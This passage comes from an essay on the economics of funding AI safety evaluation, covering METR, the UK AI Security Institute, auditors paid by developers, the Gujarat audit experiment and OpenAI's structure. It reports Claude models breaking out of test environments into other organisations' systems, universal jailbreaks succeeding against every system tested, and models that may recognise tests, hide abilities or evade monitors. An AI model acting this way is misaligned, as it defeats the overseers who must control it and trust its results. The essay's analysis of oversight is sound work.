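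If Anthropic expelled METR, journalists and politicians would ask why. That scrutiny protects METR better against expulsion than against gradual changes that outsiders would hardly notice, such as slower answers to data requests or a wider reading of what counts as confidential. A contract with a fixed term and an outside arbitrator for disputed redactions would make such changes harder, and a law giving evaluators a right of access would go further. EconoTimes reports that by 15 December 2026 Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to help embedded evaluators, covering who pays for them, what they can see and how they stay independent.

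## The UK AI Security Institute, an evaluator funded by taxpayers

The UK AI Security Institute does much the same work as METR, but it is a government body funded by taxpayers. It tests advanced AI models, often before release, researches ways to make them safer and advises ministers on the risks. Anyone can read its publications or use Inspect, its testing software. Its history is one test of Weisbrod's prediction that nonprofits supply a new public good before government does.

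### Donors came first

Donors had been paying for AI safety research for more than 20 years before the British government took it up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began as a nonprofit in 2000, under another name. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute used a $10 million gift from Elon Musk to start a grant programme for AI safety. ARC Evals, the team that became METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in early 2023.

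The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government set up a taskforce that year, and in November Sunak announced at the Bletchley Park summit that it would become a permanent institute. ARC Evals was one of the taskforce's first partners, so a donor-funded team helped the government get started.

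The order of events fits Weisbrod's theory, although DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded work on explaining and securing AI systems before 2023. Weisbrod's explanation for the order fits less well. He expected government to step in once the typical voter wanted the good. ChatGPT had made millions of voters aware of AI by 2023, but what Sunak recalled was three executives telling him that the pace of development had surprised even them. When few voters understand a public good, government may fund it because somebody persuaded a minister.

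### Money, staff and access

The taskforce started with £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year. The October 2026 budget added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends this over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60%.

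The AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Its £66 million in public funding is about $89 million, not far above the $71 million in commitments that METR raised from donors in six months of 2026.

The institute has agreements with leading developers, including a research partnership with Google DeepMind, but it has no legal power to demand a model, so developers can decline to submit one. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could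 withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

The White House dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request was in place, no increase in the institute's budget would have given it access to Mythos 5.1. A British law requiring tests before a company sells a model in Britain might not have helped either, because Anthropic had released this one only to a set of American organisations.

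In a London speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, compared the institute to the factory inspectorate created in 1833. He said Parliament's earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created the inspectorate, which had four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison favours the institute on expertise but not on powers, because the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's permission, while the institute needs an AI company's permission to enter.

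In a published letter, a UK parliamentary committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from frontier AI companies are still enough. Narayan said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary".

### What the institute has found

The institute researches some subjects that companies have little reason to study, such as persuasion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the institute, had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about political issues and measured how far the participants' opinions moved compared with a control group.

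Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which technique to use made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added much less. Models were most persuasive when their replies contained many factual claims, but the changes that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A company that sells a persuasive chatbot would have had little to gain from publishing the finding about accuracy.

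The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, pooled results from tests of more than 30 models. In under two years, the models' success rate on apprentice-level computer-security tasks had risen from roughly a tenth to about a half. The institute's experts also tried to find universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. This took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. They succeeded with every system they tested, so better safeguards had made attacks harder but had not prevented them.

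Safeguards on a company's own servers protect the public only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. The institute compared open-weight and closed models on computer-security tasks and found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This estimate is useful to any government judging how long it has to prepare. Companies that sell closed models would have struggled to convince anyone that their own estimate was neutral.

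The institute is now more worried. Its directors set out this view in November 2026 in the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the figures behind it. The length of the computer-security tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, a rise from nearly threefold to more than fivefold growth a year. Models released since February have improved faster still.

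The directors believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way (quoted in Self, *Burnham*, 2026). If so, an evaluator that has to wait for a model's release could warn too late to be useful.

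Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asked the institute to publish the letter, which supported his case for an international agreement. A minister embarrassed by such a letter might have kept it private, whereas METR can publish without a minister's approval.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also funds outside research through its Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 and offers grants of roughly £50,000 to £1 million for work on making advanced AI systems behave as intended. Researchers apply in open rounds, experts review the proposals, and successful applicants can also get computing power and advice. Topics include complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are to compute) and ways to control models that act against their operators' intentions.

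The project started with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, when the British government announced the first 60 grants, to researchers in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, so companies supplied at least a fifth of the total. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Microsoft also back the project, as do the charity Schmidt Sciences and Canadian public bodies.

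OpenAI said that its money would pay for more of the projects that reviewers had already approved and would not influence the selection. If so, the gift probably funded good proposals that would otherwise have missed out. The arrangement also gives OpenAI less control over which research is funded than its own grant programme would. OpenAI gets goodwill and, like everyone else, the published results.

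The project resembles the bargain that Weisbrod thought a few keen supporters of a public good might strike. The government, companies and charities funding it can see what the others contribute and would notice if one dropped out. The £27 million may not all be new money for safety research, because Schmidt Sciences was already funding AI safety before the project existed and might have spent its share on similar work.

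### Does public money replace donations?

Extra public spending can crowd out donations. In the seven-taxpayer example, the government supplied 40 units, and taxpayers six and seven donated another 60. They stopped when each of them valued the next unit at only its price of 70.

Suppose the government raises its supply to 70. If taxpayers six and seven still gave 60 units, the total would be 130, and the last unit would be worth only 40 to each of them. So they cut their donations by 30 units, and the total stays at 100. The extra 30 units cost taxpayers 2,100, or 300 each. Taxpayers one to five pay 1,500 more in total but get no more of the good, and the two donors save the same amount after paying their share of the extra tax.

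If the government provides 120 units instead, the next unit is worth only 50 to taxpayer six or seven, so both stop donating. Public money adds to supply here only after it has replaced every donation, so the total rises by 20 units, to 120. Those 20 units are worth about 2,400 to the two former donors and cost 1,400, so the seven taxpayers as a group gain about 1,000.

In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), the economist James Andreoni replied that people also value giving itself. Someone who gives to a lifeboat charity wants lifeboats, but also enjoys having helped. Andreoni called this enjoyment a "warm glow", and a government lifeboat doesn't provide it.

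A warm glow makes crowding out incomplete. Suppose it adds 30 to the value of a donor's first unit, 29 to the second, and so on down to nothing after 30 units. If the government supplied 40 units, donors six and seven would again give 30 each. If it supplied 70, they would give 20 each, bringing the total to 110. The next unit would then be worth 60 to each of them, plus 10 of warm glow from giving it, which equals the price of 70.

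| Government supply | Donations without a warm glow | Total | Donations with a warm glow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 110 |
| 120 | 0 | 120 | about 7 | about 127 |

Researchers have measured crowding out in other charitable fields, with very different results. Bruce Kingma's 1989 study of American public radio found that an extra dollar of government support reduced listeners' gifts by about 14 cents. Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers pooled earlier research in *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017). In experiments, where people divide small sums, an extra dollar from government reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In data on real donations, it increased them by 6 cents.

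The experiments isolate cause and effect better than real data do, but their subjects are almost certain to notice the government's contribution, while real donors often don't know about it. Real data can hide any crowding out, because an earthquake or a new disease makes both governments and donors give more.

Charities may also cut back on fundraising when they receive a government grant, before donors react to it. In *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?*, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants reduced donations by about 75 cents per dollar granted. Nearly all of the drop came from reduced fundraising. A government that wants its grant to add to supply could therefore ask the charity to keep raising money.

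Nobody appears to have measured crowding out in AI safety. Donations to METR grew as the institute did, but alarm about AI was growing too, which makes the increase weak evidence of what donors would have given without a public institute. Inspect Evals, the collection of safety tests, is a small but slightly more informative case. Donors contributed after the institute had paid for fewer staff than the managers wanted, and they would probably have given less if it had paid in full. Both of the largest donors wanted a bigger funder to take over, which suggests that they cared more about the tests than about the pleasure of paying for them.

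Crowding out would also do less harm in AI safety than the example implies, because the example has only one good. A donor who stops paying for evaluations that the government now funds can pay for something else, such as research that would embarrass ministers. The loss is greater when public money replaces a company's spending. Burnham has offered AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation of their models, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). If a company would otherwise have paid for the same tests, British taxpayers are saving it money. The institute could charge a fee for the tests, but while access is voluntary, a fee would give companies a reason to refuse.

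### The American centre and its government's priorities

The American government created an AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal agency for technical standards, at about the same time as Britain created its own. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, roughly a ninth of the British institute's later annual budget, although the American economy is about eight times larger.

In June 2025 the Trump administration changed the purpose of the US AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements, focusing mainly on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign competitors' models, and its mandate includes protecting American companies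 from burdensome regulation abroad.

The centre's evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 reflected these priorities. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The result is a public good, because any company choosing a model can use it. But an administration promoting American AI would also want to publish it, and would have welcomed the reverse finding much less.

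Britain's institute has also followed its government's priorities. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on freedom of speech. Weisbrod expected government to behave this way. Someone who wants public research on political bias in chatbots is in the position of taxpayers six and seven, and has to look to donors or universities.

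A new government can also withdraw or redirect a publicly funded evaluator's whole budget at once. Donors change their minds too, but an organisation with ten donors is unlikely to lose them all after the same election. People who want evaluation to continue under any government therefore have a reason to support both publicly funded and donor-funded evaluators, even if one kind could do the work more cheaply.

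### Worldwide benefits and national budgets

A national government has reason to spend less on AI safety than the worldwide benefits would justify. Britain produces about 3% of the world's income. If a study cost £10 million and prevented £200 million of harm, spread across countries in proportion to income, Britain's share of the benefit would be £6 million. A British minister who counts only British benefits would reject the study, although its worldwide benefit would be 20 times its cost. This is the free-rider problem among countries, and there is no world government to solve it by taxing them all.

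The United States, with about a quarter of the world's income, would gain about £50 million from the same study and should be willing to pay for it alone. The theory therefore predicts that America would supply most of the world's public evaluation and Britain would free ride. But Britain had the larger budget in 2024 and 2025, so the size of each country's economy cannot be the main explanation for what it spends. Britain also gets benefits that it doesn't share, such as early warning of threats to its own computer systems and influence over international standards. In January 2027 Britain will be leading the G20 group of large economies, and Burnham wants the group to agree a compact on AI.

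Countries can also spend money on protecting themselves. The October package included £60 million for a National Cyber Shield and £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in British infrastructure, together slightly more than the £120 million for the institute. From the world's point of view, both projects are private-good substitutes, like the burglar alarms that Weisbrod's householders bought in place of policing. They may be excellent value for Britain, but an attacker who gives up on a British hospital may try one in another country.

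Narayan acknowledged in his speech that no country could address these problems alone, partly because capable models now spread openly across borders. Britain has agreements to cooperate with Germany and Australia, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This should reduce duplication, but it also makes free riding easier. The four principles he wants the G20 to accept cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, but none commits a government to pay for any of this. If countries with half the world's income shared the cost of the £10 million study, they would get £100 million of benefit between them, and Britain would pay about £600,000 for its £6 million gain.

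### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on AI companies for much more of its resources than the Institute does. The lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million from OpenAI in computing and model credits, and up to £100 million from Anthropic in model credits, access and technical support. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) notes that none of the companies' contribution is a cash grant.

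The companies are nominally supplying two-thirds of the lab's resources, but their real share may be much smaller, since the lab might not have bought that much of their services with its own money. Some of the credits might also have gone to biological defence anyway, because OpenAI is providing trusted access through a programme it runs for such work.

Early detection of an outbreak is a public good, and the companies have reasons to contribute to it besides winning future customers. If someone used an AI model to make a disease more dangerous, better vaccines would limit the damage and the public anger at the model's developer.

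The lab's independence matters less than an evaluator's as long as it works on vaccines, because who paid for the computing doesn't change whether a vaccine protects people. But the lab's research is also meant to address biological risks that advances in AI make worse. If its scientists found that a model from OpenAI or Anthropic gave dangerous help with a virus, they would have to decide whether to publish a finding that could cost one of their main suppliers a great deal of business. METR refuses money from AI companies to avoid that position, although it accepts free use of their models.

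The government intends the lab to be an independent nonprofit with public and philanthropic funding. Like METR, it could still depend on a company's goodwill despite being a nonprofit. Having more than one supplier reduces that dependence. If Anthropic withdrew its credits after an unwelcome finding, the lab could move its work to OpenAI's models, and Google DeepMind also plans to offer access. A fixed term for the credits and a written promise that findings could not affect them would protect the lab further. The government could also leave tests of the suppliers' own models to the AI Security Institute.

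Personal ties can affect a public body even when no company pays it. Sunak, who created the institute, has since become a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* covers that appointment. The parliamentary letter about voluntary commitments also raised concern that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying job. Neither appointment shows that the institute has softened a finding. But an official paid by taxpayers still has a reason to stay on good terms with an AI company if they hope to work there later.

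Parliament can question a public body about such matters, while donors to a private evaluator may have no formal right to do so. But Parliament's questioning still depends on the institute's cooperation. In September 2026 a committee studying AI and the workforce complained, in another letter published by UK Parliament, that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date in a parliamentary recess, when members would be away.

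## Auditors paid by the companies they audit

AI companies can also pay for their own evaluations. Businesses already hire outsiders to check their accounts, and for-profit firms will check AI systems in the same way once customers, insurers or laws demand it. Clients' fees would fund this work, so it wouldn't need donations or public money.

An audit is partly a private good for the developer that pays for it. Showing a hospital a clean audit may win the developer the hospital's business, which doesn't benefit its rivals. The public good is a truthful finding that anyone can read, and the most useful finding for the public may be that the developer's safeguards don't work. The developer has good reason not to publish that finding, so even if developers buy many audits, the public could remain hardly better informed.

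Insurers have more reason to want the truth, because they lose money if they cover a company based on a false report. *Schellman CEO* (Desai 2026) describes an audit that might suit them. AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, combine a standard examination of a company's data security with quarterly technical tests of its agents. But an insurer has a financial reason to worry only about losses it has agreed to cover. If a policy pays out at most $100 million and a disaster would cost $10 billion, the other $9.9 billion doesn't affect the insurer's payout. The insurer can also keep what it learns private.

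### The White House accord and the Illinois law

Much of the new demand for AI audits comes from government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

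1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

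Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. An outside auditor could try to get out of one of the company's test environments to check whether the company has sealed them.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies agreed in early December to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. Each company sets its own standards, so a company with low standards could pass easily.

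The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves telling the public. The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai warns that an auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks, in which case customers might read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. These are good examples, though Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who can perform them. She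 also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers.

The accord may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which had arranged outside evaluations before the White House announced the deadlines. It could change more at SpaceX, whose AI business received one of the Future of Life Institute's failing grades.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by enacting SB 315, which makes audits compulsory for large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't require an annual outside check. Under the Illinois law, a developer that dislikes an audit's findings can't stop being audited, but if it can still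 choose its auditor, it can look for a more lenient one.

### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced one such appointment shortly before the accord. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees. They can also check whether Anthropic is keeping its safety promises.

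Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, more than double the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 budget. With that much money, Accenture could follow far more of what happens at Anthropic than METR's six embedded staff can. Accenture also knows how businesses use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not.

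Anthropic is paying Accenture directly. It said in the same announcement that a shared pool or government should pay for such work, but that neither source of funding existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

A month later Anthropic explained that independent evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. By one measure, Accenture easily passes the financial test. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion.

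But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts at the energy company Enron, which provided well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue in 2000. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron that year, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and the partners who handled Enron depended on it much more than the firm did. Faculty's managers may also care a great deal about a contract that hardly matters to Accenture as a whole. Accenture's programmers rely on Claude Code too, and a damning report could embarrass Accenture in front of any clients it had advised to use Claude.

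None of this means Accenture will be dishonest. But Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so outsiders will have little basis for judging Accenture's first report if it is favourable.

### How the choice of auditor biases the result

Suppose an auditor earns $800,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. It finds a serious flaw, and an honest report would probably lose it the client and the remaining $4 million. If it plays down the flaw, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, which would cost it $20 million in lost business elsewhere. The expected cost of playing it down is $2 million, so the auditor expects to lose more by reporting honestly. If the chance of discovery were 30%, the expected cost of playing it down would be $6 million, and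 the auditor would expect to lose less by reporting honestly.

Audits can be biased even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors would put the chance of a serious accident from the same model at 1%, 3% and 5%. If the developer knows roughly how strict each one is, it can hire the first. Readers of the published report will then see an honest estimate of 1%, when the average of the three auditors' estimates is 3%.

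Making the auditor a nonprofit would not solve this. The nondistribution constraint protects payers who want good work but can't check it, but here the payer is the developer, which may be content with a lenient audit. The people at risk are the audit's readers, who pay nothing. A nonprofit auditor that lost a $2 million contract might have to lay off staff, so it would be under much the same pressure as a for-profit firm. Who chooses and pays the auditor matters more than whether it is a nonprofit.

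### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when companies no longer choose their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required an annual audit from factories with a high potential to pollute. Auditors visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

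The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a sample of 473 factories. For two years they placed about half of these, chosen at random, under a new system with four main changes:

1. **Random assignment.** Factories no longer chose their auditors.
2. **Central payment.** The auditors' money came from a central pool, not from the factory.
3. **Fixed fees.** The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit, so auditors did not have to cut corners to compete on price.
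4. **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke. Back-checks showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

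Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old rules caused the false reports more than the auditors' characters did.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. They had good reason to act once the regulator had accurate readings, because it could fine or close them.

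The economists tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Without back-checks, randomly assigned auditors might have been independent but lazy. Gujarat was convinced enough to introduce random assignment statewide in 2015.

### Which changes would work for AI

Central payment would be the easiest to copy. The six companies that signed the accord could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and an independent body could hire the auditors. A developer would owe its share even if it disliked a report. If contributions averaged Anthropic's $200 million a year, the fund would receive $1.2 billion annually, more than 13 times the UK institute's 2025 budget.

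If the fund were voluntary, however, a company could leave after a bad report, and the others would have to pay more or accept fewer audits. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Congress set a precedent after the Enron scandal when it created a board to inspect public companies' auditors and made those companies pay for it.

Random assignment needs a good supply of auditors. Many engineers can measure smoke, but few people outside the AI companies can tell whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities. Suppose there are only five competent audit firms, and two have close ties to a given developer. The developer will soon know the other three well. It may also object to an auditor that worked for a rival the year before and knows the rival's plans. Accounting firms handle this with confidentiality rules and separate teams, which would be harder for small evaluators.

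A fixed fee suits a factory audit because the auditor takes the same measurements each time. Nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find out whether a new model can evade its monitors, and under a fixed fee each extra week of searching would reduce the auditor's profit. The fund could instead pay a set rate for staff time. Some auditors might then work slowly, but that is a smaller danger than having them stop too soon.

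Back-checks would be the hardest to copy in full. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit on those readings. Few measurements of AI are as settled. METR's estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving varied widely with the method of analysis. If an auditor reported a speed-up of 1.3 times and a back-check found 2.5, the difference would not show that the auditor was lying. Paying auditors to match the second team might only lead them to guess what it would conclude.

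Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team can check whether the developer ran all the tests it had promised, whether its monitoring covers every agent, and how often a fixed set of jailbreaks works on a particular version of a model. Auditors could report these facts separately from their overall judgment of the risk, and another expert could give a second opinion on that judgment. Even repeatable tests can mislead if the model recognises them and behaves better than usual, because both teams would then get the same wrong answer.

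### Companies that sell safety

Other AI safety firms sell software that monitors AI agents, blocks jailbreaks or looks inside models for signs of trouble. Supporters of for-profit safety firms think these firms can grow faster than charities and have more practical effect.

For-profit auditors can raise money quickly. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators, raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. A nonprofit would have had to persuade donors to give that money away, while Goodfire could offer investors a share of its future profits. It can also offer shares to its staff, which helps it recruit in a field where METR has had trouble competing with AI companies' pay.

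Customers give a firm feedback as well as money. If nobody buys a monitoring tool, the firm soon learns that it is too slow or solves the wrong problem, whereas a research team with a patient donor may take years to find out. A product can also stop harm as it happens, which a published report can't do. For example, software between a bank's AI agent and its payment system can stop a suspicious transfer. Once such software is on sale, a government can more easily require banks to use it.

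These firms will build what buyers want, and buyers pay mainly to protect themselves. Suppose a firm has one team free for a year. The team could build a filter that stops AI agents from leaking banks' customer data, which would bring in $5 million. Or it could develop a test of whether models help strangers make weapons, which would be worth $50 million to the public but bring in only $500,000. The firm will build the filter, which is useful but, like Weisbrod's burglar alarms, mostly protects the buyer.

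A donor could change the decision by giving the firm a little over $4.5 million on top of the revenue from the test, on condition that the firm publishes the test. Donors shouldn't refuse a firm such a grant just because it is a business, provided they can check the result. A donor who invests in the firm instead has much less say over what it builds.

Investors can also create new conflicts of interest. Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, which evaluates Anthropic's main rival. A rule that forbids evaluators from owning shares in developers would not prevent this, because here a developer owns shares in the evaluator.

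### What a law can add

Grants can pay for better tests, more auditors and second opinions, but they can't make a developer open its records or publish what an auditor finds in them. Developers that signed the accord can break their promises, and those that didn't sign, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, have no obligations to auditors under it.

A law can impose duties of access and disclosure on the developers it covers. The duty of access would let an auditor see unreleased models and internal records, and talk to staff, even if the company objected. The duty of disclosure would make the company publish who carried out the audit, what it covered and left out, and what serious problems it found. The regulator could settle disputes about which details should stay secret, so that the company would not have the final say.

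Gujarat's factories had such duties before the experiment began, yet their audits were mostly useless for identifying which factories were breaking the rules. So the law should also take the choice of auditor away from the developer and give the regulator power to act on a bad report. Without that power, an honest audit may embarrass a careless company but not change what it does.

If a law lists compulsory tests, the list could be out of date within a year, and auditors might work through it without looking for new dangers. A law could instead require auditors to report any serious risk they find and leave the tests to a technical body that can revise them quickly.

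Donors could help prepare for the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, by funding a training programme for auditors or a public set of repeatable tests. Either would benefit every developer and regulator, so no single audit firm has enough reason to pay for it. If only two or three firms are competent by 2028, developers could have trouble finding an auditor they don't already know well.

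## OpenAI, a nonprofit that raised capital from investors

Evaluators and auditors check an AI developer from outside. OpenAI's founders tried to make the developer itself trustworthy by organising it as a nonprofit, so that nobody who controlled it could profit from carelessness. But OpenAI soon needed far more money than donors would give, and it changed its structure in 2019 and again in 2025 to attract investors.

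| Period | Who could receive profits | Who controlled the lab | Who could act for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Nobody | The nonprofit's board | The attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| 2019–2025 | Investors and employees up to a cap, then the nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | The same attorneys general |
| Since October 2025 | All shareholders, including the nonprofit | A company board that the nonprofit appoints | The same attorneys general, who now have written conditions to enforce |

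### Why donations were not enough

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. A donor to OpenAI in 2015 was in much the same position as a donor to Hansmann's milk charity, because nobody could check whether a year of OpenAI's research had made AGI safer.

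The founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but donors gave only about $130 million. Meanwhile, the cost of the computing power OpenAI needed rose steeply. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, states that GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier. The letter also puts the cost of GPT-3 in the billions, which is hard to believe, since Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in only $1 billion by then. Later costs show that donations would have fallen short. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft (Fortune, 2025). That is nearly 2,000 times what donors had given, and about two-fifths of what Americans gave to all charities in 2024, though OpenAI will spend it over several years.

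Weisbrod's donors could also make a difference with small sums, because every extra 70 in the seven-taxpayer example bought a complete unit of the public good. A leading AI model can't be bought in small units like this. A lab with a tenth of the money needed could build a weaker model or study other people's, but OpenAI says in its charter that it has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society.

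A nonprofit can borrow, but AI research was too risky for an ordinary loan. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of success. To break even, a lender who gets nothing if it fails must receive $10 billion if it succeeds, which makes the loan effectively an investment.

Hansmann anticipated this problem, arguing that nonprofits invest too little because they can't sell shares and struggle to borrow, and that tax exemption could compensate by letting them keep more of their cash. Shaviro (1997) recounts this argument in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, but considered it weaker than Hansmann's explanation of why nonprofits exist. The exemption would have done little for OpenAI, because a lab that makes no profits has no tax on them to save.

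### Capped profits and employees' shares

In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. The nonprofit's board kept control, and each investor agreed to a cap on returns. OpenAI set the cap for the first investors at 100 times their money, with any excess going to the nonprofit. OpenAI also warned investors that the mission took precedence over profit and that they might never receive any.

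Investors' stakes raised money for computers, which a lab must pay for before it has anything to sell. Employees' stakes were meant to help OpenAI compete for staff. A nonprofit can pay its staff well as it goes, but rival companies were offering engineers shares that might multiply in value. OpenAI's lawyers say it could not recruit and keep the best people without offering them something similar.

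These stakes brought back the profit motive that the nondistribution constraint is meant to remove. In Ghatak's model, a nonprofit's manager gets none of the saving from low quality, *c*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>l</sub>, but an employee who owns a fraction *s* of the business gains *s*(*c*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>l</sub>). If skipping some safety tests would add $100 million to profits, an employee who owned 0.1% of the business would gain $100,000. The nonprofit still could not pay out its own surplus, but many of the people who built and tested its models now had a reason to want profits.

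Until returns reached the cap of 100 times the original investment, each extra dollar of profit went to the same people as in an ordinary company. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years.

OpenAI had anticipated part of the problem. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules helped protect the board's decisions from directors' own financial interests, but employees could still reject those decisions.

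### The board crisis of 2023

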